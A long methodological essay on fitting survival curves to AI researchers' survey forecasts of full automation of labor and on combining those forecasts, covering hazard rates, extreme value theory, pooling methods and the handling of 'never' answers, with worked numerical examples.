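The same reasoning gives limits for the combined FAOL forecast in 2116, which was 93 years after the 2023 survey. In the fixed-years half, the average answer for 2073 was about 25%, so the average for 2116 is somewhere between 25% and 100%. Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers gives tighter limits for the other half:

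- At least half of these respondents put the 50% date within 70 years, and at least 15% put the 90% date within 35 years. Their average for 2116 is therefore at least 31% (0.15 × 90% + 0.35 × 50%).
- At least half put the 90% date at 100 years or later, and at least 15% put even the 10% date that late. Their average is therefore at most 83%.

AI Impacts weights the two halves equally, so these summaries imply a combined probability for 2116 of between about 28% and 92%. The published figure of 50% is well inside that range, but so are 35% and 80%.

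An assumption about the hazard rate narrows the limits. Suppose a respondent gives 10% within 20 years and 30% within 50 years, which is close to the FAOL group's average answers of 12% and 25%. The average hazard rate between years a and b is

[ln S(a) − ln S(b)] / (b − a),

which comes to 0.53% a year for the first 20 years and 0.84% for the next 30. If the rate then stays at 0.84%, the CDF reaches 54% at 100 years and 80% at 200. If the rate is never lower than that after year 50, the probability at 100 years is at least 54%, and if it is never higher, the probability is between 30% and 54%. Choosing a family of curves amounts to choosing what the hazard rate does after the last answer.

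### The hazard rates of five curves

The table gives the formulas for five families of distributions, following Rodríguez's *Parametric Survival Models* (2001). *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) lists all of them except the gamma as commonly used. λ is one divided by a time scale, and p is a shape parameter. P(k, x) is the CDF of a gamma distribution with scale 1, f is the density, and φ and Φ are the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution. For the lognormal, z = (ln t − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time.

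| Curve | Survival probability S(t) | Hazard rate h(t) | Hazard rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−λt) | λ | constant |
| Gamma | 1 − P(k, t/θ) | f(t) / S(t) | approaches 1/θ |
| Weibull | e^(−(λt)^p) | pλ(λt)^(p−1) | rises if p > 1, falls if p < 1 |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ(z) | φ(z) / [σt(1 − Φ(z))] | falls to zero |
| Log-logistic | 1 / [1 + (λt)^p] | pλ(λt)^(p−1) / [1 + (λt)^p] | falls to zero, roughly as p/t |

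The gamma hazard has no simple formula in general, but it does when k is a whole number. *Normalised Local Hazard Plots* (2026) gives the case k = 3, which in the notation used here, with u = t/θ, is

h = (1/θ) · (u²/2) / (1 + u + u²/2).

The rate starts at zero, reaches half its limit when u is about 2.7 and then levels off slowly, reaching 82% of the limit at u = 10. Once the rate is nearly constant, the remaining probability halves about every 0.69θ years. A gamma curve with k above 1 therefore implies that the chance of the event in a given year, if it has not happened yet, rises at first and later stays about the same.

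The hazard of a Weibull curve with p above 1 has no such ceiling and keeps rising as a power of time. With a log-logistic curve, the survival probability falls roughly as t^(−p), so each halving takes longer than the one before.

Sources disagree about whether a hazard rate that falls to zero makes sense. *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) concludes from this property that the lognormal is unsuitable for survival or failure-time data, whereas *Parametric Survival Distributions*, a set of course notes, calls it common in engineering reliability. The objection is reasonable for a machine part that wears out but weaker for a forecast, because a forecaster's hazard rate can fall simply through learning.

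Suppose someone thinks that full automation is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a hazard rate of 2% a year, or a hard one, with a rate of 0.1%. Their overall rate starts at 1.05%. If 100 years pass without full automation, the probability of the easy case falls from 50% to 13%, which lowers the overall rate to 0.35% even though neither underlying rate has changed.

*The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for a mixture of an exponential and a gamma distribution. The combined hazard always falls at first, although the gamma's hazard rises throughout. So a forecaster's overall hazard rate can fall for a time even if they expect progress to make the event steadily more likely under every hypothesis.

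### One pair of answers, five forecasts

The earlier respondent gave 10% within 20 years and 30% within 50 years. An exponential curve has one adjustable number and cannot match both answers. If it passes through 30% at 50 years, it gives 13% at 20 years.

The other four families have two adjustable numbers each and can match both answers exactly. For the Weibull, the first step is to take minus the logarithm of the survival probability, which equals (λt)^p:

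- at 20 years, −ln 0.9 = 0.1054
- at 50 years, −ln 0.7 = 0.3567

The second number is 3.385 times the first, and 50 years is 2.5 times 20 years, so 2.5^p = 3.385 and p = ln 3.385 / ln 2.5 = 1.331. The scale, 1/λ, is about 108 years. At 100 years, (λt)^p is 0.897, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.897) = 59%. Doubling the time to 200 years multiplies (λt)^p by 2^1.331, or 2.515, which brings it to 2.257 and the probability to 90%.

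The lognormal calculation instead uses the normal quantiles for 10% and 30%, z = −1.282 and −0.524, which give σ = 1.210 and μ = 4.547. For the log-logistic, (λt)^p must equal the odds of 1 to 9 and 3 to 7, so p = 1.473 and the scale, 1/λ, is 89 years. The gamma parameters must be found numerically and are about k = 1.44 and θ = 74.7 years.

The fifth curve is a Weibull that levels off at 40%. It represents a respondent who assigns a 60% probability to the event never happening, which some surveys and forecasting panels let people state. Dividing the two answers by 0.4 gives 25% and 75%, and a Weibull with p = 1.716 and a scale of 41 years passes through both.

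| Curve | 10 years | 35 years | 100 years | 200 years | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 4.1% | 19.9% | 59% | 90% | 82 years | 203 years |
| Gamma | 4.0% | 20.0% | 58% | 86% | 84 years | 227 years |
| Log-logistic | 3.8% | 20.2% | 54% | 77% | 89 years | 395 years |
| Lognormal | 3.2% | 20.6% | 52% | 73% | 94 years | 445 years |
| Weibull capped at 40% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 40% | 40% | never | never |

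Among the four curves that rise to 100%, the choice of family changes the 50% date by at most 12 years. If the answers came from the 2023 survey, the curves would reach 50% between 2105 and 2117, and 90% between 2226 and 2468. The 50% dates are closer together because the curves only have to rise from 30% to 50%, so their hazard rates have had little time to diverge.

The capped curve, unlike the others, has no 50% date. Anyone who publishes a median after 2100 is therefore assuming that the respondent thinks the event is more likely than not to happen eventually, which a respondent who answers 10% and 30% has not said.

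### If a century passes without arrival

The curves differ most in what they imply about the second century if nothing happens in the first. The chance of arrival between years 100 and 200, given no arrival by year 100, is

[F(200) − F(100)] / [1 − F(100)].

For the Weibull this is (0.895 − 0.592) / 0.408, or about 74%.

| Curve | Hazard at 50 years | Hazard at 100 years | Hazard at 200 years | Chance in the second century |
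|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.95% | 1.19% | 1.50% | 74% |
| Gamma | 0.93% | 1.07% | 1.17% | 68% |
| Log-logistic | 0.88% | 0.80% | 0.57% | 49% |
| Lognormal | 0.82% | 0.68% | 0.51% | 44% |
| Weibull capped at 40% | 0.68% | 0.05% | almost 0% | 0.7% |

If the event has not happened after a century, its chance per year has risen under the Weibull curve. Under the lognormal, that chance, the hazard rate, peaks at about 33 years, between the respondent's two answers, and then falls. The capped curve places nearly all of the chance that the event will ever happen before year 100, so if it has not happened by then, the probability that it never will has risen from 60% to over 99%.

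A smaller probability that the milestone never arrives is much harder to tell from a slow curve. A Weibull capped at 80% that matches the same two answers gives 56% at 100 years and 77% at 200, almost the same as the log-logistic. If the milestone hasn't arrived in the first century, the capped Weibull implies a 46% chance that it arrives in the second, compared with 49% for the log-logistic. But the log-logistic reaches 90% after 395 years, while the capped curve never does.

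These percentages assume that people learn nothing during the first century except that the event has not happened. Someone in 2123 would also know how far the technology had come and why it had stalled, and could reasonably reach a very different figure. The calculation is still useful for checking a forecast today. A researcher could ask respondents to suppose that full automation has not happened by 2123, and then to estimate the chance that it happens in the following century. If a respondent answers 10%, the fitted gamma curve does not match their belief.

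### Why a closer fit cannot choose the tail

Statisticians usually choose between families by checking which one fits the data better. *Parametric Survival Distributions* describes a check for the Weibull, which is whether a plot of ln(−ln S) against ln t forms a straight line. Rodríguez describes a similar plot for the log-logistic, using the log odds. Two answers are too few for these plots to show which family fits better, because any two points lie on a straight line.

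A third answer allows only a weak check of which curve fits best. AI Impacts asks about 10 years as well as 20 and 50, and at 10 years the five curves range from 3.2% to 4.1%. Respondents mostly answer in round numbers such as 0%, 5% or 10%, so an answer of 5% does little to identify the curve closest to their beliefs. A question about 35 years would not help much either, since the five curves are within about one percentage point of each other there.

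A curve that fits the answers perfectly up to year 50, the last year in the questionnaire, can continue in any way after that, as long as it never falls or exceeds 100%. Any measure of fit that uses only the years in the questionnaire, including squared error and log loss, gives all these continuations the same score. More precise answers or a larger sample would not help to choose between them, because the answers would still cover only the same years.

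Epoch AI, a research organisation, fitted gamma curves to fill in missing values when it compared published AI forecasts. It warned that this step was subjective in important ways and that it expected the results to misstate what respondents believed.

Adamczewski found that the combined forecast hardly changes with the choice of curve. *Hysteresis and Duration Dependence of Financial Crises in the US* (2016) explains that the generalised gamma, one of the families he tried, includes the gamma and the Weibull as special cases and approaches the lognormal as a limit. His comparison therefore covered a good range of hazard shapes. But all the standard families he names rise to 100%, so his result is weak evidence about what would happen if some respondents' curves levelled off.

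A cap also matters more than the choice among ordinary families when forecasters are scored. *AI Timelines*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, contains a guess that even the best forecast built from causal factors would beat a simple curve by only one or two bits. Each bit is a factor of two in the probability given to what happened. Suppose the event happens in the second century. The Weibull gave that outcome a 30% chance and the lognormal 21%, a difference of half a bit. The curve capped at 40% gave it 0.4%, about six bits behind the Weibull.

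### When a theory could choose the curve

Adamczewski accepts that analysts may sometimes override respondents' answers if they have a strong theoretical reason to use a particular family of distributions. He gives the example of a normal distribution, which would be justified if experts think of the quantity, or ought to think of it, as the sum of many small independent contributions.

Engineers have theoretical reasons of this kind for machine parts. *Assumptions/Prerequisites*, part of a reliability handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several grounds for choosing a distribution. One is how a part fails. Another is multiplicative degradation. If damage grows by many small random percentages, the time to failure tends to be lognormal. A third is an extreme value argument, which in its usual form leads to the Weibull distribution. In that form, a part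 has many weak points and fails as soon as the first one does, so its lifetime is the minimum of many possible lifetimes.

The gamma also has a theoretical basis. Rodríguez notes that when k is a whole number, the gamma describes the waiting time for k events that arrive at random at a constant rate. A forecaster who thought that full automation required exactly three breakthroughs, arriving one after another at random at the same known rate, would have a gamma curve with k = 3. Few people could defend the number or the rate. If the forecaster is unsure of the rate, the combined curve is a mixture of gammas with a heavier tail, for the same reason that the mixture of easy and hard problems had a falling hazard.

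FAOL requires all occupations to be automatable, so its date is the maximum of the dates for single occupations. The weakest-link argument for the Weibull concerns a minimum, so it does not apply here. *AI Timelines* suggests the Fréchet distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, for the maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution. But occupations are not independent, since a single general advance could make hundreds of them automatable within a few years. Even if they were independent, the maximum would follow a Fréchet distribution only if the dates for single occupations already had heavy tails, and whether the tails are heavy is what the analyst was hoping to find out.

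### What extreme value theory requires

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events beyond the range of past observations, such as a flood higher than any on record. A forecast for 2116 also lies beyond the data, so the theory seems like a natural tool for choosing the tail.

Its central result says that many different distributions have similar tails when seen from far enough out. Let X be the quantity of interest and u a high threshold. Then, for a large class of distributions, the chance that X exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u at all, is approximately

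(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ (xi) that determines how heavy the tail is. The tail falls as a power of y if ξ is above zero, falls exponentially if ξ is zero, and ends at a finite maximum if ξ is below zero. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that most well-known distributions satisfy the necessary condition, and that analysts estimate ξ and σ from the observations above the threshold.

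A survey respondent's three answers do not meet these requirements, first because they are points on a curve of belief about one event, not observations. *Treatment Effects in Extreme Regimes* (2023) notes that fitting distributions to maxima generally takes many repeated observations. A hydrologist can get these by measuring the highest flood in each of a hundred years, but full automation of labor can happen only once and has not happened yet.

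The 774 answers to the FAOL question are a sample of researchers' opinions. An analyst could fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the latest dates and estimate how late a date the most extreme of 10,000 respondents would give, but that would describe how much researchers disagree, not the chance that automation takes 300 years.

The answers also do not cover the tail. A fixed-years respondent who gives 30% at 50 years leaves 70% of the probability above the highest possible threshold and gives no numbers beyond it. In the fixed-probabilities framing, an analyst could use the 10% date as the threshold and calculate ξ and σ from the other two dates. That would leave no answers to check the result, and few people would call the remaining 90% of the probability a tail.

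Extreme value theory's condition also fails if the event might never happen. As the threshold moves later, the event never happens in a growing share of the remaining cases, so the distribution of excess waiting times does not settle into the required shape. The theory therefore cannot be used to rule out that the event never happens, because applying it requires assuming that the event will eventually happen.

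Even where the condition holds, it may be of little use at the relevant distance. The Weibull, gamma and lognormal all have ξ = 0 in the limit, yet their 90% dates in the worked example were 203, 227 and 445 years away. They become similar in the theorem's sense only much further out.

Engelke and colleagues write that "there is no information in regions without data", so any guarantee about those regions requires further assumptions. Extreme value theory assumes that the largest observations already show the regular pattern of the far tail. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) calls relying on that pattern an "act of faith" and adds that uncertainty can grow sharply further into the tail.

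Large samples do not remove this uncertainty. Janotti, Henriques-Rodrigues and Pedroso de Lima (2026), in *Long-Term Tail Modeling in Survival Analysis via Extended Generalized Pareto Distributions*, fitted three versions of a generalised Pareto model to the survival times of 2,982 heart-failure patients, of whom 1,286 had died. The curves were nearly indistinguishable during the observation period, but the estimates of ξ were −0.37, 0.24 and 1.97. The estimate of −0.37 implies that no patient could live more than about 51 years after entering the study, while the estimate of 1.97 implies an infinite average survival time.

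The models were also tested on simulated data, where the true answer was known. With a true ξ of 0.5 and 50 observations, half of them cut off before the event, the simplest model was wrong by 1.2 to 1.7 on average. With 500 observations, the error fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, but a survey respondent provides only three numbers.

Janotti and colleagues also note that when a survival curve flattens towards the end of a study, analysts may conclude that some patients will never experience the event, but the plateau may only mean that the study was too short. Capped curves are ambiguous in the same way, because a respondent whose answers rise slowly from 20 to 50 years might think the event might never happen or might just expect a long wait.

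Some newer methods leave the tail uncertain instead of using a formula to fill it in. *survextrap* (2023) describes software for health policy in which the hazard rate can change at any time, so its long-term estimates are precise only when the long-term data are strong. A similar approach applied to FAOL would produce a very wide range of 50% dates from the fixed-years answers. Researchers would need to ask about later years to narrow that range. A fourth question, about the chance within 100 years, would distinguish the respondent who has 59% in mind from the one who has 40%, but the tail after 2123 would still be as uncertain as the tail after 2073 is now.

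## Combining many respondents into one forecast

Grace and colleagues obtained the 2023 FAOL date of 2116 by taking the mean probability for each year across 774 fitted curves. There are several other ways to combine the curves, and Adamczewski found that the choice of method has a large effect on the result, unlike the choice of curve family.

### Four methods

Here, Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the event has happened by time t, Qᵢ(p) is the time at which Fᵢ reaches probability p, and n is the number of respondents.

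- Averaging probabilities means taking the mean at each year: F(t) = (1/n) · ΣFᵢ(t). Statisticians call this a linear pool, or vertical averaging, because a CDF plot has probabilities on its vertical axis.
- Averaging years means taking the mean at each probability: Q(p) = (1/n) · ΣQᵢ(p). *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) calls this Vincentization, and other papers call it quantile averaging or horizontal averaging.
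- The median takes the middle respondent's value instead of the mean.
- The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, Fᵢ/(1 − Fᵢ), then multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Analysts can take the median of the probabilities at each year or the median of the years at each probability. Adamczewski believed that the two give the same curve except in some degenerate cases, but he had no proof. They do give the same curve for an odd number of respondents with continuous, rising curves. If the median probability for 2100 is at least 50%, then more than half of the respondents give at least 50% for that year. Their 50% dates are therefore 2100 or earlier, so the median 50% date is too. The same argument works in reverse, and for every other year and probability.

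With an even number of respondents, the median is usually the midpoint between the two middle answers. If those answers are far apart, another way of calculating the median can give a different result.

### A group with two opinions

Suppose that half of the respondents have an exponential curve with a mean wait of 20 years, and the other half have one with a mean wait of 1,000 years. Averaging the probabilities gives a survival probability of

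S(t) = ½ · e^(−t/20) + ½ · e^(−t/1000).

After 58 years, the first term is 0.028 and the second is 0.472. They add up to 0.50, so the averaged curve is at about 50%. It reaches 80% when S(t) falls to 0.2. By then the first term is practically zero, which leaves ½ · e^(−t/1000) = 0.2, or t = 1000 · ln 2.5 ≈ 916 years.

| Years until the curve reaches | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early half alone | 4 | 14 | 32 |
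| Late half alone | 223 | 693 | 1,609 |
| Average of probabilities | 10 | 58 | 916 |
| Average of years | 114 | 354 | 821 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25 | 58 | 101 |
| Median, if the early group is slightly larger | 4 | 14 | 32 |
| Median, if the late group is slightly larger | 223 | 693 | 1,609 |

The same opinions can put the 80% date anywhere from 32 to 1,609 years away, depending on how they are combined. The averaged curve reaches 50% at 58 years, but nobody in the group thinks the chance by then is close to even. The early respondents put it at 94.5% and the late respondents at 5.6%.

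### Where averaged years break down

Averaging years works in this example because the longest mean wait is only 1,000 years. In the 2023 survey, a few answers of "never" probably explain the mean of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. Adamczewski concludes that averaging years would place any probability of the event essentially infinitely far in the future. He considered using the geometric mean instead but found that it has its own problems. The median was the only way of combining years that he could apply.

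*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging respondents' cumulative probability curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal. It shows that the mean of the combined distribution is the average of the individual means, whatever the angle. One respondent with a mean of millions of years would therefore raise the combined mean by the same amount at any angle.

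### Where averaged odds break down

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to extreme probabilities than the ordinary mean does. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. Between the first pair and the second, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

Averaging log odds is sensible if an extreme probability reflects strong evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither found it. Each expert gives the third bed just under 50%, so their ordinary mean is also just under 50%. Logarithmic pooling, which works on the same principle as averaging log odds, gives the third bed about 95%, because it combines what the two experts have ruled out.

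If one survey respondent gives FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, the product of the odds is zero, so the combined probability is also 0%, whatever the other 773 people answered. This happens even though the respondent cannot know that FAOL won't arrive by then. A single 100% makes the combined probability 100%, and the result is undefined if both occur. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski also found that in nearly every year, many fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that the computer treated them as exactly those values. Computers store tiny probabilities more precisely than probabilities just below 100%, so very confident forecasts round to 100% sooner than very sceptical ones round to 0%.

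Analysts can avoid the collapse by winsorising, which replaces every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The limit then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found informally that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean when he set the limits at about 10% and 90%. He considers these limits extreme, since half of the respondents had answered questions about exactly those probabilities.

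### Why the late dates depend on the most sceptical respondents

When analysts average probabilities, the hazard rate of the combined curve is

h(t) = ΣSᵢ(t)hᵢ(t) / ΣSᵢ(t).

The combined hazard rate is an average of the respondents' hazard rates, weighted by their survival probabilities, so people who expect early arrival influence it less as time passes. In the two-group example, it falls from 2.55% a year to 0.37% after 58 years and 0.14% after 100. By then, 99% of the remaining probability comes from the late group.

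Changes in the two groups' opinions affect the 50% and 80% dates differently. If the early group's mean wait falls from 20 years to 10, the 50% date falls from 58 years to 34, while the 80% date stays at 916. If the late group's mean wait instead doubles to 2,000 years, the 50% date rises only from 58 years to 68, but the 80% date doubles to 1,833.

Disagreement alone can therefore produce a long tail, just as uncertainty between an easy and a hard problem did for a single forecaster.

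### The 2023 answers under two methods

Adamczewski compared the survey's standard method with his own preferred forecast, which uses the median and treats HLMI and FAOL as one question.

| Forecast | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

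The combined forecast has the earliest 80% date, although half of its weight comes from the FAOL answers. (Fewer people answered that question, so Adamczewski resampled their answers to give the two questions equal weight.)

Adamczewski's use of the median instead of the mean must account for most of the difference. Merging the HLMI and FAOL questions cannot explain it. In 2103, the averaged HLMI curve is still below 80% and the averaged FAOL curve is below 50%, so the average of the two is below 65%, while his median curve gives 80%. In 2048, his median is lower, at 20%, while the average of the two curves would be roughly a third. He also used a different family of curves, but that had little effect on the combined forecasts.

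He found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations in the survey. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median curve concentrates the probability in a shorter period. A few respondents with high probabilities raise the mean above the median in early years, and a few with low probabilities pull it below the median in late years.

For FAOL, most respondents' fitted curves are close to 100% by 2500. Those respondents contribute almost nothing to the 20% probability that FAOL still hasn't happened by 2843, so that date depends on a sceptical minority. If one of the 774 respondents switched from near certainty that FAOL would have happened by some year to near certainty that it would not, the averaged probability for that year would fall by only 0.13 percentage points. But the averaged curve is so flat between 50% and 80% that a change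 of that size moves a date in that range by about three years on average.

### When half say almost 0% and half almost 100%

Adamczewski plotted the distribution of individual probabilities for FAOL in several years. In 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves were still very low. In 2080 and 2100, they formed one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. He describes opinion in those years as extremely polarised, and found no polarisation as strong for HLMI in any year.

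The 50% date of 2110 falls just after this period, so it does not mean that a typical researcher sees an even chance by then. AI Impacts describes its aggregate as an equal mixture of the fitted distributions. This suggests that if someone repeatedly picked a respondent at random and then drew a random date from that person's curve, half the dates would fall before 2110.

The curve fitting probably exaggerates the polarisation, since least squares can turn a stated 90% into more than 99%. But the raw answers were also widely spread. Part of that spread comes from how the questions were framed, so Adamczewski acknowledges that some would call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of divided.

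Researchers may not know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

When respondents are split into two groups, the 50% date is sensitive to the size of each. If the late group in the two-group example makes up 45% of respondents instead of half, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 42 years. If it makes up 55%, the curve takes 101 years. A change of several decades between surveys, such as the move of the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116, could therefore come from a small share of respondents switching groups.

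The 2023 data contain a milder case of this sensitivity. Grace and colleagues compared researchers from the two conferences in the earlier survey with those from the four venues they added. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and by more than six years for FAOL.

### Confidence intervals and the spread of opinion

The survey's plots show a 95% bootstrap confidence interval around the averaged curve. To calculate it, analysts draw many new samples of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and average the curves in each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. It estimates how much the average would change if a different sample of researchers from the same population had answered.

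The interval does not show how much researchers disagree. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample, not to a convergence of views. Adamczewski calculates that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

In the two-group example with 774 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the averaged probability at 58 years runs from about 47% to 53%, but every individual respondent's probability is more than 40 percentage points away from that interval. The averaged curve is fairly flat there, so the same sampling error makes the 50% date much less certain than the probability. In 95% of samples, the date would fall between about 45 and 83 years.

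Some of the survey's charts show another range, from the 25% date to the 75% date of the averaged curve. Grace and colleagues say this range represents the uncertainty participants expressed, not the error in estimating it. Because the range comes from the averaged curve, it combines each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people.

Adamczewski replaces the confidence interval with a band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. For HLMI and FAOL together, the band runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. He is very confident that showing this band is an improvement. None of these ranges shows how much the combined forecast would change under a different averaging method.

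### The mean or the median

One argument for averaging probabilities is mathematical. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that weighted averages are the only rules for combining probabilities that preserve unanimity and are independent. A rule preserves unanimity if, when everyone gives the same forecast, the combined forecast is the same too. It is independent if the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give to that event. The median of the CDFs is not independent for an event such as "between 2050 and 2100", because the median values for 2050 and 2100 can come from different people.

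The mean also reflects how sceptical a minority is. Suppose 51% of respondents are certain FAOL will happen by 2100 and 49% are certain it never will. The mean probability is 51% for 2100 and every later year, while the median is 100%. The median would badly mislead someone deciding whether to prepare for a world without full automation.

But when new evidence arrives, averaged probabilities depend on whether the analyst updates before or after averaging. Suppose a century passes without the event in the two-group example, and nobody learns anything else. Exponential curves have constant hazard rates, so both groups still expect the same waits as before, and averaging their updated curves again puts the 50% date 58 years away. If the analyst instead updates the original averaged curve, the 50% date is 686 years away, because the century of waiting then counts as evidence that the late group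 was right. Statisticians say that a method with this inconsistency is not externally Bayesian. The same book cites a proof that the linear pool has this defect, and another result that it performs poorly for simple normal distributions when the experts' estimates are far apart.

Studies of forecast combination also suggest that averaging probabilities makes tails too long. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), if the individual forecasts are realistic on average, their linear pool (the average of their probabilities) is underconfident, and the problem grows with disagreement among the forecasters. Averaging years is better calibrated but still not satisfactory. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, notes that both methods give the same mean, but averaging probabilities adds the disagreement about the mean to the spread. In the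 two-group example, the mean is 510 years either way, while the standard deviation is 860 years for averaged probabilities and 510 for averaged years. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that averaging the probabilities of two normal distributions gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging their quantiles gives a single peak with tails generally thinner than either original's.

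If these findings carry over to the survey, 2843 is too late as an 80% date for FAOL. They may not carry over, because they depend on individual forecasts being reasonably realistic, and few of the respondents had thought extensively about the subject. Analysts can sometimes correct a combined forecast by adjusting it to match past outcomes, but there are no past outcomes for full automation.

The median's main advantage for late dates is that it doesn't depend on exactly how extreme the extreme curves are. People who answered 0% for every year have nearly arbitrary curves, and whether these rise in the 23rd century or the 40th changes the mean but affects the median only if it moves them across the middle. The drawback is that in a divided group, a few people changing sides can move the median from one cluster to the other.

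Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option and says he chose the median only because it gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities or years. He rates the effect of this choice on the numbers as high, and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

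## The chance that it never happens, and forecasts with conditions attached

Gamma, Weibull and lognormal curves all rise towards 100%. If a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that full automation will never be feasible, fitting one of these curves moves that 40% into later centuries, which turns doubt that automation will ever be feasible into a forecast that it will come late. Zhang and colleagues fitted gamma curves while acknowledging that some of their respondents may hold such doubts.

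### A curve that can stop below 100%

A simple way to represent the doubt is to write the CDF as a product:

F(t) = c · G(t).

Here c is the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) is an ordinary CDF for its timing, given that it happens. F levels off at c, so the probability that the event never happens is 1 − c.

The year in which F reaches a probability p is the year in which G reaches p/c. If c is 80%, the 50% date is the year in which G reaches 62.5%. For an exponential G with a mean of 50 years, the 50% date moves as follows:

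| Probability that it ever happens (c) | 50% date |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35 years |
| 80% | 49 years |
| 60% | 90 years |
| 51% | 197 years |
| 50% or less | does not exist |

A 50% date exists only if c is above 50%. At c = 50%, G would have to reach 100%, which it only approaches, and at any lower c it would have to exceed 100%. Likewise, an 80% date exists only if c is above 80%.

When analysts average probabilities, the combined curve levels off at the average of c, the probability each respondent gives to the event ever happening. The combined forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) can therefore reach 80% in 2843 only if researchers, on average, think it more than 80% likely that full automation will ever be feasible, and AI Impacts did not ask them how likely they think that is.

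The 50% date is less sensitive to the choice of curve. Suppose a fifth of the respondents resembled the one in the earlier example whose curve levels off at 40%. Replacing their gamma curves with capped ones would lower the combined probability by about 4 percentage points after 100 years and about 9 after 200.

### Surveys that offered "never"

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that included "never" as a possible answer. They invited 549 people from two conferences, a Greek AI association, and a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 170 replied. The question was when machines would match a typical person in most professions. For each of three probabilities, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

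| Probability | Ticked "never" | Share of respondents | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% | 2022 |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% | 2040 |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% | 2075 |

Someone who ticks "never" at 90% may still expect the event to happen, but their probability never reaches 90%, so they put the chance that it never happens above 10%. The ticks therefore set limits on each person's c. If respondents were consistent and all 170 answered, 2 of them put the chance of never above 90%, 5 put it between 50% and 90%, 21 between 10% and 50%, and the other 142 at 10% or less. The average chance of never was then between about 4% and 18%. At the upper end, a combined forecast would level off at 82%, barely high enough to have an 80% date.

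Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If they left them out of the medians as well as the means, the median of 2075 for a 90% chance covers only the 142 people who named a year. Counting the 28 who answered "never" as later than any named year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years. The correction to the 50% date is small, because only seven people answered "never" for it.

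Only about 1% of the FAOL group in the 2023 survey appear to have answered "never" for a 90% chance, although full automation of every occupation is a much harder milestone. The lack of a "never" box probably explains part of the difference, but nobody can say how much, because the two surveys were a decade apart and sampled different kinds of researchers.

How many people answer "never" also depends on the wording of the question. In an opening question about research approaches, 17.8% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only two people then ticked "never" for a 10% chance of success, so most of the 30 must have named a year by which they saw at least some chance of it.

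"Never" answers have been more common in surveys where people choose one answer from a list. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, taken at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of 123 people, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 80 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, and 25% chose "never" while 67.5% chose "more than 25 years".

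These shares show how many people chose each answer, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Someone who sees a 40% chance of never and a 30% chance for each of two periods may well choose "never" as the most likely option. Someone else who sees a 30% chance of never may choose a period, and the results then don't show that 30%.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts when the chance of high-level machine intelligence, as Müller and Bostrom define it, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They could choose one of six years from 2025 to 2100, with separate options for "after 2100" and "never". The median 90% date was 2109 for the AI experts and 2118 for the robotics experts.

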